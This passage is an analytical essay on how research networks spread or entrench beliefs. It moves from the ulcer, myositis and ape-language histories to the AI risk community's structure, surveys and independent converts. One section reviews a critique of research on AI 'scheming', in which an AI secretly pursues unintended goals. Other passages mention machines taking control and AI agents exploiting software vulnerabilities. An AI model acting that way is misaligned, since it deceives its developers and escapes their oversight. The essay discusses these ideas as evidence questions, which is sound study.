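Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked that claim. If Palmer led scientists to abandon the bacterial hypothesis, they must still have been considering it in 1953. The three searched PubMed, a database of medical literature, for English-language papers on the causes of peptic ulcers from 1943 to 1953, and analysed 162 of them. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and three of those listed bacteria among several candidates. The word "acid", or a word containing it, appeared in 145.

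A broader search by the same team also found no sign that Palmer's study had an effect. PubMed lists about 2,600 papers on peptic ulcers from 1943 to 1953, of which ten also mention bacteria, and about 3,250 from the next eleven years, of which 13 do. The share is 0.4% in both periods. The counts are tiny, and most of the first ten papers concerned other matters, such as infections after an ulcer had burst. Still, if Palmer had driven researchers away from bacteria, the share would probably have fallen.

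Several other developments had already turned researchers away from the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Early bacteriologists had blamed the wrong germs. Edward Rosenow, for example, thought that streptococci from infected teeth and tonsils reached the stomach through the blood, and he advised surgeons to remove the sources of infection. Other researchers could not reproduce his results, and his theory had lost its standing by 1940. Surgeons had some success treating ulcers by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion, and a surge of ulcers among soldiers in the Second World War drew attention to stress. Radomski and colleagues do not claim to know which of these developments mattered most.

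Their study also covers only one language, one database and one decade, and citation records from the period are too sparse to show how many people cited Palmer. Nor can it rule out that some earlier misleading result spread too widely. The failures to reproduce Rosenow's work are one candidate, because they were evidence against streptococci but may have discouraged people from looking for other bacteria. But that would be a new network explanation, and someone would have to find evidence for it.

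Others have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same episode. A 1940 study, which Palmer cited, had stressed the importance of silver staining for detecting such bacteria. Warren and Marshall later used a silver stain to find *Helicobacter*. In *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, Šešelja and Straßer conclude that information flowed too poorly among ulcer researchers. If people can blame the same mistake on both too much communication and too little, we can learn very little about the network from the mistake alone.

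Frey and Šešelja tried to settle the matter with a modified version of Zollman's simulation. They kept only the runs that resembled the accepted history, in which researchers pursued both hypotheses for decades, then agreed on the wrong one for less than a third of the total time, and finally found the right one. Out of about 310,000 runs for each network, 21,705 matched this history when the network was a ring, but only 1,802 did when it was fully connected. Fully connected groups usually settle on one hypothesis too early to match the history. Based on this history alone, we should therefore guess that ulcer researchers were poorly connected, which is the reverse of Zollman's diagnosis.

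In the lecture *Agent-Based Modeling as a Philosophical Method*, Šešelja (2026) used this result to argue that Zollman's model does not explain cases like the ulcer one, and repeated that the accepted history is wrong. Both points weaken Zollman's explanation, but together they don't make a stronger case, because the first depends on the history that the second rejects. If researchers had already lost interest in bacteria by 1943, the wrong consensus lasted at least ten years longer than Frey and Šešelja assumed, and they may have counted the wrong simulation runs.

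Radomski and colleagues doubt that a better example could replace this one. In a better example, scientists would have to pursue a good hypothesis and then drop it, mainly because misleading results had reached all of them. Usually some scientists stay loyal to a good hypothesis when the evidence seems to turn against it, so the field ends up with a controversy instead of a false consensus. A result that everyone reads also has more readers who might notice its flaws. Modellers have linked their simulations to other episodes, including tobacco, Lyme disease and DES, a drug that doctors once gave to prevent miscarriages. Šešelja objects that nobody has tested whether the model fits the episode in any of these cases.

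### A protein in muscle

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg measured a network instead of simulating one. He studied a belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many researchers believed that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, the protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that it injures the fibres. At least 200 papers had called this likely or treated it as fact, and it influenced which treatments researchers tested.

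Greenberg collected all 242 English-language papers in PubMed that addressed the claim up to October 2007. These papers cited one another 675 times. He recorded what each paper said about the claim and whether each citation supported it, and a colleague checked a sample of his work.

Four of the papers with original data on patients' muscle supported the claim and had become authorities on it. All four came from the same laboratory, and two probably reported mostly the same data. Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted the claim. The four supportive papers received 94% of the ten papers' 214 citations, or about 50 each, while the other six received about two each.

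Greenberg noticed these six papers when he drew the network as a diagram, with papers as points and citations as lines, because they had original data but hardly any lines leading to them. He then read them. Three came from independent laboratories and covered 35 patients in all. In 28 patients no muscle fibres were affected, and in the other seven no more than five were, although a typical sample contains thousands. Two more papers came from the laboratory that had produced the four authorities. They reported that related molecules also appeared in regenerating muscle in other diseases, so they were not specific to myositis. One of these two also traced beta amyloid to immune cells that had invaded the muscle. Its authors never cited those data again, though they cited other original data on the protein 104 times.

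A computer can identify the authorities in such a network from the citation links alone. It can't tell whether a study was neglected unfairly, because researchers also ignore bad studies. Greenberg had to judge the science to decide that. He found serious weaknesses in the four authorities, which did not count how many fibres were affected and used chemicals that could not distinguish beta amyloid from the larger protein it comes from. Researchers had left out the six contrary papers without anyone publishing a criticism of them.

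The claim spread mostly through papers that contained no data on it. Citations form a chain when one paper cites a second that cites a third, and 95% of the chains supporting the claim passed through four review articles by a single research group. Between 1996 and 2007 the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold to 636, while critical ones reached only 21. Later papers also restated some guesses as fact. One paper had suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes", and a later paper cited it for the claim that the deposits come before other damage.

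In a simulation for the study, Greenberg altered the network so that every supportive statement also acknowledged the contrary findings available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then became authorities, so selective citation was enough to explain why they had lacked that status. But the simulation changed only the citations, and authors who had to mention the contrary results might still have believed the claim.

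Greenberg says explicitly that he did no experiments on whether the claim is true. He showed that its authority was unfounded, which is a reason to stop believing it on authority. The reasons to think it false came from laboratories that had examined muscle. The mechanism was also quite different from Zollman's. Contrary results failed to reach these researchers, and many may simply have trusted what their colleagues wrote, whereas in Zollman's model misleading results overwhelm researchers who have shared everything. Greenberg suggests this was possibly an information cascade, like the marble game in which people repeat earlier guesses and disregard what they drew themselves.

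Later researchers have used similar methods elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a citation map of 51 studies of an operation to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. It reports a "frenzy of mutual citation" among authors who believed in the operation, while an article that questioned its effectiveness received only two citations. That is a good reason to ask for a trial, but only a comparison of patients with and without the operation can show whether it helps. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traces claims about irrigation through thousands of documents to see how often they lead back to one that gives no source or does not contain the claim, though a figure with no source can still be roughly right.

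### Robots as referees

A single case, however well documented, can't show whether close communities go wrong more often than others. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, come nearest to answering that question. They studied published claims that a particular drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular gene in human tissue. A separate research programme used robots to measure the effects of thousands of compounds on cells, and its data covered 51,292 of these claims, from 3,363 papers.

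A claim counted as replicated if the robots' data showed an effect in the same direction as the claim, up or down. By this measure, 55.6% of the claims replicated, compared with the 50.3% expected by chance. The rate was about 60% for claims on which the robots' results were consistent across experiments.

To study networks, Danchev and colleagues needed claims that several papers had supported, and they found 2,493 for which the robots' results were also consistent. For each claim, they measured centralisation, meaning how much a few researchers dominated the authorship of the papers about it. The odds of replication for the most centralised claims were 0.36 times those for the least centralised (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.48). So if 80% of the least centralised claims replicated, about 59% of the most centralised would.

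They also measured how much the papers on a claim overlapped in their authors. The odds of replication were about six times as high for claims with the least overlap as for claims with the most. The two measures are related, so this figure should not be combined with the one for centralisation. When the researchers put all their measures into one model, centralisation and the amount of published support accounted for most of the differences in replication.

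Two papers on the same claim also disagreed less often when they had an author in common. They disagreed about the direction of the effect 1.1% of the time, compared with 11.1% for papers with no shared authors. This agreement could mislead a reader who saw only the papers, because a claim studied only by a centralised community was about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper, even when many papers supported it.

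Nobody assigned scientists to centralised and decentralised communities at random, so something else might explain part of the difference. Some effects, for example, may be so difficult to study that only one team studies them, and hard to replicate for the same reason. Danchev and colleagues tried to address this by adjusting for how much each effect varied between the robots' experiments, and the difference remained.

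The study also does not directly test the Zollman effect, although its introduction cites simulations of dense networks. Zollman's result was about density, whereas the study's measure of centralisation is about inequality. The overlap in authors is closer to density, but it records who worked together rather than who heard about whose results. The findings support a more general worry that several papers by the same people are weaker evidence than they seem.

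The researchers could learn this only because they could check the claims against the robots' results, which came from outside the communities. None of the 3,363 papers referred to the robots' data. Danchev and colleagues acknowledge that the robots' results contain errors too, but these errors do not depend on who had collaborated with whom. Without the robots' results, the researchers could have measured centralisation for every claim but would not have known whether it was a bad sign.

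### Apes and sign language

In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner took in an infant chimpanzee, Washoe, from the American space programme and taught her sign language. She learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". Francine Patterson raised a gorilla, Koko, who learned more than a thousand signs. By 1978 researchers thought they were close to talking with apes.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) describe how researchers across the field of ape language misled themselves. The Gardners raised Washoe like their own child, and Patterson called herself Koko's mother. Proof that an ape could use language would have made any of them famous. They recorded the most impressive sign combinations without working out how often such combinations would occur by chance, and they had never settled what would count as language.

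Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, was as hopeful as anyone. He named his chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky and imagined taking him to the African jungle as an interpreter. But he also set out to document every interaction between Nim and his trainers. When he counted the signs in the videos, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One "sentence" of 16 signs was a string of pleas for an orange, with no grammar. Terrace published his results in 1979, and funders withdrew from the field.

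Before Terrace made his recordings, a critic could have accurately pointed out that the ape researchers loved their animals, wanted to be famous and enjoyed press attention. But this was also true of Terrace, and it would have been just as true if Nim had really been making sentences. The recordings made it possible to check whether Nim was, because they showed what the trainers were doing when he signed.

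It isn't clear that the network mattered much in this case. Summerfield and colleagues describe motives and poor methods, but don't measure who talked to whom. They also mention Clever Hans, a horse that amazed crowds in the early twentieth century by tapping out the answers to sums. The trainer was cueing Hans with his breath, again without knowing it. One man could make this mistake without a research community, so several trainers who had never met might have made it separately.

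Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tell this history as a warning about research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They think much of this research also relies on anecdotes, lacks control conditions, has no clear theory and describes machines in human terms. They add that most of the papers come from "a small set of overlapping authors" in a tight-knit community that expects very powerful AI soon, which creates a constant risk of groupthink. They don't measure this overlap or compare it with other fields.

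They also don't use it to argue that the findings are false. They conclude that the research so far is too weak to support strong claims either way about whether current systems scheme. They say they don't dismiss scheming, or even the possibility that AI threatens human existence, and that they want better experiments because they take these risks seriously. They also credit some of the research with good controls and openness about data.

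Summerfield and colleagues anticipate the objection that scheming could be so disastrous that people should accept even weak evidence of it. They reply that letting the stakes influence how one reads the evidence can itself lead to groupthink. That seems right about how to read evidence, but people can still take precautions against a danger while admitting that the evidence for it is weak. Summerfield and colleagues concede another objection, that the analogy with apes fails because AI systems are improving quickly. A careful study that found no scheming in today's systems would therefore be weaker evidence about future systems than Terrace's study was about apes.

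### Finding the error first

The evidence that people had been wrong, or had believed something without good support, came from stomach samples, muscle biopsies, robots and videotape. In Greenberg's case, the network then helped explain why a poorly supported claim had remained accepted for so long. His map also led him to six studies that most of the field had overlooked. Someone could use such a map to find neglected evidence while a question is still open, without assuming which side the evidence will favour.

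Starting from known mistakes also biases the evidence. Someone explaining a mistake will look for something unusual about the people who made it, and most groups of scientists have friendships, shared funders and strong hopes that could be offered as the explanation. Few people look for the friendships that helped a field reach the right answer. We therefore can't use a collection of close communities that went wrong to estimate how often close communities go wrong. Danchev and colleagues avoided this bias because they did not select their claims for having failed. They found a disadvantage for centralised communities, but only for claims about drugs and genes, which robots can test by the thousand.

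## What is known about the network through which AI risk belief spread?

Researchers have described the AI risk community in some detail but have measured very little of it. The one large measurement covers who writes conference papers with whom. The other evidence is an academic study of the community's habits, some careful journalism, and surveys and interviews of members about their views. Applying a network model would also require knowing who gets evidence from whom, which nobody seems to have recorded.

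### Forums, forecasts, papers and prizes

The fullest academic description of this network is *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, a 2024 paper by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues. They asked how the AI safety community sustains itself and how its members produce what they regard as knowledge. According to Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre where Ahmed presented the research, they examined web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research papers, and prize competitions.

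Forums and career advisers bring in newcomers and steer them towards particular jobs. Research papers can provide evidence, because readers can check the methods. Forecasts put dates and probabilities on advances in AI, but they mostly give conclusions rather than evidence. They might therefore be a good place to start looking for the repeated counting that misled Assaad's simulated agents. Ahmed and colleagues describe the community's practices but don't test for such an effect.

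Their paper opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and moves on to the forums. She takes a job building language models and spends her spare time reading safety papers that other forum members posted. If many believers followed this path, they first encountered the arguments among people who already accepted them, as a debunker would suspect. Her story can't be used to estimate how many believers did so, or how many students read the same book and lost interest.

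In the interview *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Ahmed said she noticed a "tightly clustered community" while she was a graduate student at Berkeley. She decided to study it in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving it large sums of money. Some of that money paid for a term off teaching for computer science professors, who considered it an ordinary grant. Ahmed also kept meeting people who wore effective altruism merchandise but told her they liked the community without agreeing with all its ideas. A grant or a friendship is therefore poor evidence of what someone believes. Public records may also miss some ties, since Ahmed has seen forum users advise one another not to mention a project's connection to effective altruism.

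Bankman-Fried's company collapsed in late 2022. Ahmed recalls asking her co-authors why their study would matter if the community had dissolved a year later, but by 2024 it was bigger than ever. So the community did not depend on that one donor. But it still had other donors, and ChatGPT's release in the same month as the collapse made AI a popular subject, so the episode is weak evidence of how much money matters to the belief.

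Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine neighbouring communities in depth, so their work can't establish that this community is more closed than others. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott compare effective altruism's work on neglected tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety. They argue that claims to scientific and technical expertise are central to how the movement justifies its philanthropy in all three areas. If so, the habits that critics notice in AI safety may be common across the wider movement.

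### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often safety researchers write papers with researchers in AI ethics, which studies present harms such as biased decisions. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to discard papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. They scored each paper by the share of its matching terms that came from the safety list, and scored each author the same way. They then took the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and linked any two who had written a paper together.

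They found that 83.1% of the links stay within one camp. The figure is 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher because a link between the camps lowers both camps' figures but counts only once in the total. For every 100 links between the camps, these percentages imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 links stay within a camp.

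If researchers had chosen co-authors without regard to camp, about half the links would still have been within a camp. The actual share, 83.1%, is much higher, but the method produces part of the difference. Roytburg and Miller labelled authors using the same papers that link them, so writing a paper together makes two people's labels more alike. Someone who has written only safety papers can't be linked to someone who has written only ethics papers, because any paper they wrote together would count towards both their scores. Every link between the camps therefore involves at least one author who has used both kinds of term. Such authors make up 51% of the network, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of two sealed groups.

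Roytburg and Miller also looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. 58.0% of these chains pass through the most connected 1% of authors, about 46 people. Roytburg and Miller conclude that communication between the fields depends on a few brokers. To check this, they assigned the authors' labels at random, leaving the links as they were, and repeated the calculation.

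| Measure | Actual labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Links that stay within one camp | 83.1% | about 50% (estimated from the reported shares) |
| Shortest paths between camps through the most connected 1% | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Shortest paths between camps through the most connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs within five links of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% |

When labels are assigned at random, the most connected 1% still carry 52.9% of the paths. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the network's overall structure, which has a few prolific people at its centre, and has little to do with the divide between safety and ethics.

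The distances between authors also suggest a smaller divide than the headline figure does. Five or fewer links connect 23.6% of safety–safety pairs, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs and 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another. When Roytburg and Miller linked papers that shared an author, only 46.5% of the links from safety papers led to other safety papers. They attribute this mixing to a small number of hubs, and the figure did rise to 62.0% when they removed the 400 most connected points.

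### What co-authorship leaves out

People write papers with colleagues who work on the same problems, so shared topics alone will produce clusters of co-authors. Cardiologists mostly write with other cardiologists, for example, and nobody treats this as evidence that they are insular. AI safety and AI ethics researchers do work on different problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 papers from two ethics conferences. Terms such as "injustice" and "facial recognition" were typical of the ethics papers, while technical bugs and inputs unlike a system's training data came up more in the safety papers. Testing whether safety researchers are unusually closed would require comparing these two fields with another pair of neighbouring fields whose topics differ about as much.

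The two literatures have also grown more alike, mainly because safety papers have come to resemble ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that researchers' use of AI writing tools may explain some of the recent convergence.

These studies also count people as safety researchers whether or not they believe in AI risk. Roytburg and Miller's safety terms include "existential risk" and "power-seeking", but also "robustness", "explainability", "testing" and "human feedback". The language model was supposed to keep any paper about making advanced systems reliable, including papers on stopping chatbots from producing harmful text. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that safety papers most often deal with problems such as poor modelling choices and faulty benchmarks, which an engineer could work on without having any opinion about extinction.

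Roytburg and Miller's map of the network is missing many believers because it leaves out preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, and forums such as LessWrong. It also starts in 2020, when Yudkowsky and Bostrom had already been writing about the danger for well over a decade. Publishing together in 2023 can't explain why two people were already worried in 2015. Even if the map went back far enough, two believers might have become linked because they already agreed, so the link is not by itself evidence that one persuaded the other.

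Co-authorship is also not the same as the flow of evidence. Roytburg and Miller treat it as a sign of active collaboration and acknowledge that ideas also spread in other ways. Co-authors have usually seen the same data, but a stranger who reads their paper carefully has seen it too. In Zollman's sense of a link, a forum's readers are linked to everyone who posts results there, even if they have never worked together.

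### Money, offices and publication habits

Transformer describes ties closer to those that critics have in mind, though it relies on interviews and examples rather than counts. Its account of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, shows how closely the field's institutions are connected. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. The center's founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired people from Coefficient Giving and other organisations close to effective altruism.

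Geography strengthens these ties. The field is concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where funders and researchers often share a few buildings. Alex Altair, who was recruiting for a small research team, told Transformer that it was much easier to hire someone he already knew, because he would have to vet a stranger. This is sensible, but if most employers do the same, newcomers will tend to be friends of existing members.

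The community's publication habits may matter more for the models, because they affect who sees which evidence. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues. Some replied that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Others said they didn't know how to write such papers or were too busy. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in this field.

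Many safety researchers post their work on LessWrong, where anyone can read it, so their results easily reach people outside the community. It is less clear whether outside results reach the community. Researchers in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems, keep rediscovering published methods. If this is common, community members could also miss outside evidence that AI is less dangerous than they think, although a direct challenge to their main belief is harder to overlook than an unfamiliar method.

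Independent checks may also be rare. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten papers on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. None supported its central claim by citing an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break the system. But new papers can hardly cite replications that nobody has had time to do. The sample is also tiny, and Navaie says that mainstream AI research has limited independent verification too. Nine of the ten papers did substantively discuss their limitations or the remaining risks.

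Pressure inside AI companies may discourage claims about AI risk rather than encourage them. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Another former employee described lawyers and communications staff combing through papers for anything that might look bad. If these accounts are typical, outsiders see too little of the alarming evidence, and the companies would be more like the propagandist in Weatherall and colleagues' model than like a community whose members frighten one another.

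Transformer's main funder, Coefficient, belongs to the network the article describes. That tie would likely make the article gentler on the community, so its criticisms are probably more credible than an opponent's. But the article gives only selected examples and doesn't compare AI safety with other fields. It concedes that academics also marry one another, so often that universities have a name for the problem of finding a couple two jobs in the same place.

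### How far the insiders disagree

In February 2026, 59 leaders and researchers who were due to attend a summit on existential risk estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. Half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Respondents also disagreed about when AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do more than 90% of the jobs in today's economy, with answers ranging from 2027 to 2045.

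All 59 respondents put the danger at 5% or more, which most people would call substantial, so there was a consensus on AI risk belief in the broad sense. (The question covered more than extinction, and one respondent put the chance of extinction alone below 10%.) But they disagreed widely about the size of the danger. Their estimates ranged from 5% (odds of 1 to 19) to 95% (odds of 19 to 1), a 361-fold difference in odds.

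A spread like this doesn't rule out Zollman's mechanism. In a fully connected group, everyone receives the same data and multiplies their odds by the same factor, so the ratio between any two people's odds never changes. Tess began with six times Ruth's odds that drug B was better, and still had six times Ruth's odds after both had given up on it. The spread fits less well with the yes-or-no reports in Assaad's simulations, which made agents nearly certain of the same answer. It also suggests that these 59 people don't simply move towards the average of their colleagues' estimates, since years of doing so should have brought their numbers much closer.

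The respondents were not a random sample, and the lowest answer does not show how many people heard the arguments and were not persuaded. One researcher complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain views, had recommended memos by prominent members, and had then presented the survey as showing agreement among the field's leaders. His complaint was mainly about priorities. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more effort on the danger that people will use AI to seize power, a subject that several of the memos had promoted. The organisers accepted that the event selected for people concerned about existential risk, but replied that many respondents had probably answered before reading the memos.

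*Big Picture AI Safety*, an older set of interviews published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, gives a similar impression. It covers 17 safety experts interviewed between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted, at least to some degree, the familiar story in which an AI system with the wrong goals takes control of the world, and two explicitly rejected it. Others worried more about extreme inequality or the gradual collapse of human institutions. The interviewer found more opposition to the standard views than he had expected.

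When the same experts named mistakes the field had made, common answers included too much reliance on theoretical argument, too little independent thought, and insularity. Some insiders therefore agree with the critics about these problems, though they still think AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The interviewer asked participants to give their own views rather than defer to others, presumably because he thought deference might affect their answers. All 17 took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and none came from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so the interviews probably missed both the sceptics and the most pessimistic people.

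### Density and insularity

Critics usually complain that the AI risk community is insular, meaning that few of its links lead outside it. The Zollman effect concerns density, which is the share of possible links inside a group that exist. Neither measure can be worked out from the other. For example, a group of 20 members has 190 possible internal links, and it could have few or all of them with the same proportion of its total links leading outside.

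| Links inside the group | Links to outsiders | Density | Insularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ring: 20 | None | 11% | 100% |
| A ring: 20 | Three each: 60 | 11% | 25% |
| Everyone linked: 190 | None | 100% | 100% |
| Everyone linked: 190 | Thirty each: 600 | 100% | 24% |

Zollman's simulated groups have no outsiders, so all of them are completely insular, and insularity can't explain why his rings did better than his fully connected groups. His results therefore don't support the claim that insular groups are more often wrong. Roytburg and Miller's 73.5% for safety researchers is not evidence about density, because it compares links inside the camp with links to the other camp without counting the links that could exist but don't.

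Insularity could still matter in his model, because a group without outside contacts can stay mistaken for longer. When the three fully connected doctors gave up on B, Tess's odds that it was better were 0.35. Suppose she has a friend at another hospital who still gives B to ten patients a round and gets six successes, the average result. Each of the friend's reports multiplies Tess's odds by 2.25. Two reports raise them to 1.78, so she goes back to testing B, and her colleagues see new results.

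Economists have studied the two properties together. Homophily, their term for people's tendency to associate with others like themselves, produces insular groups. In *How Homophily Affects Learning and Diffusion in Networks*, Golub and Jackson (2008) found that the effect of homophily depends on how people communicate. If messages spread by broadcast or along the shortest path, only density matters. If people repeatedly average their neighbours' beliefs, homophily greatly slows learning, and density makes no difference once it passes a low threshold. If the community consists of several smaller circles, this slow averaging may be another reason why the 2026 estimates remain so far apart.

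Whether homophily helps or harms learning also depends on the model. In *Social Learning with Endogenous Information and the Countervailing Effects of Homophily* (Aybas and Jackson, 2026), people learn what to do by watching how things turn out for their friends. Homophily harms learning when the network is sparse and improves it when the network is dense enough. Friends with similar needs are better guides, but they may all make the same choice and never discover how the alternatives would have worked out. The benefit probably carries over poorly to AI risk, since whether AI will cause a catastrophe doesn't depend on a person's needs. The harm carries over more easily, because like-minded researchers may all neglect the same line of inquiry.

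Nobody has published a figure for the density of the AI risk community. Roytburg and Miller's distances suggest that published safety research is sparse, since fewer than a quarter of the pairs of authors are within five links of each other. In a fully connected group, every pair is directly linked. In Zollman's model, this sparseness would help safety research reach the truth on a hard problem. But if a link means having read the same post on LessWrong, many of the same people may form a nearly fully connected group.

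## Have people outside the network reached the same view independently?

Members of a network can share the same errors, so independent agreement from outside the AI risk community is stronger evidence than more agreement within it. If people with no tie to the community came to believe in AI risk from their own evidence, its network can't explain their belief, and critics have less reason to think it explains anyone's. People who got the belief from the community don't provide this independent check, since they may have picked up any errors it made.

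### What a crowd of dependent judges is worth

Suppose n people estimate the same quantity, and each person's error has variance σ², a measure of how far the estimates typically stray from the truth. If the errors are unrelated, averaging cancels most of them, and the error of the average has variance σ²/n. If the errors of any two people have correlation r, the variance is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n

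A smaller group of m independent people would be just as accurate, where

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

| People asked | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 2,778 | 2,778 | 97 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

If the errors of 100 people have a correlation of 0.1, averaging their estimates is about as accurate as averaging nine independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, it is about as accurate as averaging two. For a correlation of r, the equivalent number of independent estimates never exceeds 1/r, however many people one asks, because averaging removes individual errors but not the error everyone shares.

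Agreement alone doesn't make r high. A hundred people with good thermometers will agree about the temperature because each has measured it. The formula penalises shared mistakes, and nobody has measured how similar people's mistakes about AI are. Even people who have never met could make similar mistakes if they all grew up on the same films.

A few people whose mistakes have different causes can provide better evidence than a large group whose mistakes share a cause. If agreement among a hundred insiders is only as strong as evidence from two independent judges, then agreement among five outsiders who judge independently of the insiders and of one another is stronger evidence.

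### Turing, Wiener and Good

Some of the founders of computing worried about machines taking over long before there was a community to persuade them. Alan Turing predicted in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would soon outstrip us, and that at some stage we should expect them to take control. Wiener published an essay on machine dominance in 1960. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed every person in intelligence could design even better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) traces the idea of self-improving AI back at least to Good.

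A network that formed decades later can't have caused these statements, so people can evidently arrive at the worry by reflection. The statements are weaker evidence that the worry is correct, because none of these men had a capable AI system to examine. They also had links to one another. Good had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park during the war, Wiener had met Turing, and Turing's lecture cited Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* for the idea of machines in control.

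Good did not believe in AI risk in 1965 either. He opened his paper with the claim that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, notes that Good also required the machine to remain controllable enough. The AI risk community later adopted his argument and his phrase, so Good and Bostrom are not fully independent sources.

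### Researchers who changed their minds

Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he had come to think digital systems might learn in a better way than brains do. Thousands of copies of one model can each study something different and then pool what they learn by copying numbers, whereas people must pass on knowledge in sentences. He had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did.

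Bengio has said he knew the arguments for years, partly from a book by Russell, but did not take them very seriously. He changed his mind after ChatGPT turned out to be far more capable than he had expected at that point.

Neither man discovered AI risk, but people can check an argument they didn't invent. A mathematician who works through a colleague's proof gives us more reason to believe it, provided she would have objected to any gap she found. Hinton's point about copying comes from his own decades of work on neural networks, and he could have made it even if LessWrong had never existed. But his point is only a reason to expect very capable machines. The step from there to catastrophe follows arguments that the community had been making for years.

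Bengio's account also counts against Gebru's suggestion that a conversation with Tegmark converted him, because in his telling he had already heard the arguments and accepted them only after new evidence about machines. But people are often wrong about why they changed their minds, and public warnings and AI capabilities both grew in the months after ChatGPT's release, so the timing fits social influence as well as new evidence.

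Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, knows the same systems and has argued with both of them in public. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), he thinks the probability of an AI catastrophe is effectively zero. His dissent makes the two conversions slightly more informative, because it shows that someone in their position could hear the arguments and reject them, but it also offsets some of their weight. News coverage also favors converts over professors who hear the arguments and remain unconvinced, so a list of famous converts is weak evidence of how often the arguments persuade experts.

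Later statements by the same people are weaker evidence of independent agreement than the number of signatures suggests, because people who sign a common text have usually talked to one another first. In September 2026, for example, a group of AI pioneers that included Hinton warned of an intelligence explosion, as Olson (2026) reported in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*.

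*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, has the same weakness on a larger scale. The signatories see a real risk that AI development will accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Some cite direct evidence. Dawn Song, for example, points to tests in which AI agents discovered and exploited vulnerabilities in real software. But the statement doesn't mention extinction, and the companies have hired many people from the AI safety community. Colleagues could also see who had signed, and seeing other people's choices is what leads players astray in the marble game.

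### What AI researchers at large think

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at six leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). They wrote to about 20,000 and 2,778 answered, a response rate of 15%. The median respondent put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance.

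The survey came from AI Impacts, a Berkeley group with ties to the AI safety community, so people who share its concerns may have been more likely to reply. Grace answers in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that about 95% of those who began the survey finished it. Only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought little or very little about it gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else.

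This is good evidence against the charge that worried people dominated the survey, although it doesn't show what the other 85% think. But it is weak evidence that respondents formed their views independently. Someone who can't remember ever thinking about a question has no evidence of her own, and her 5% may just mean "very unlikely, but who knows".

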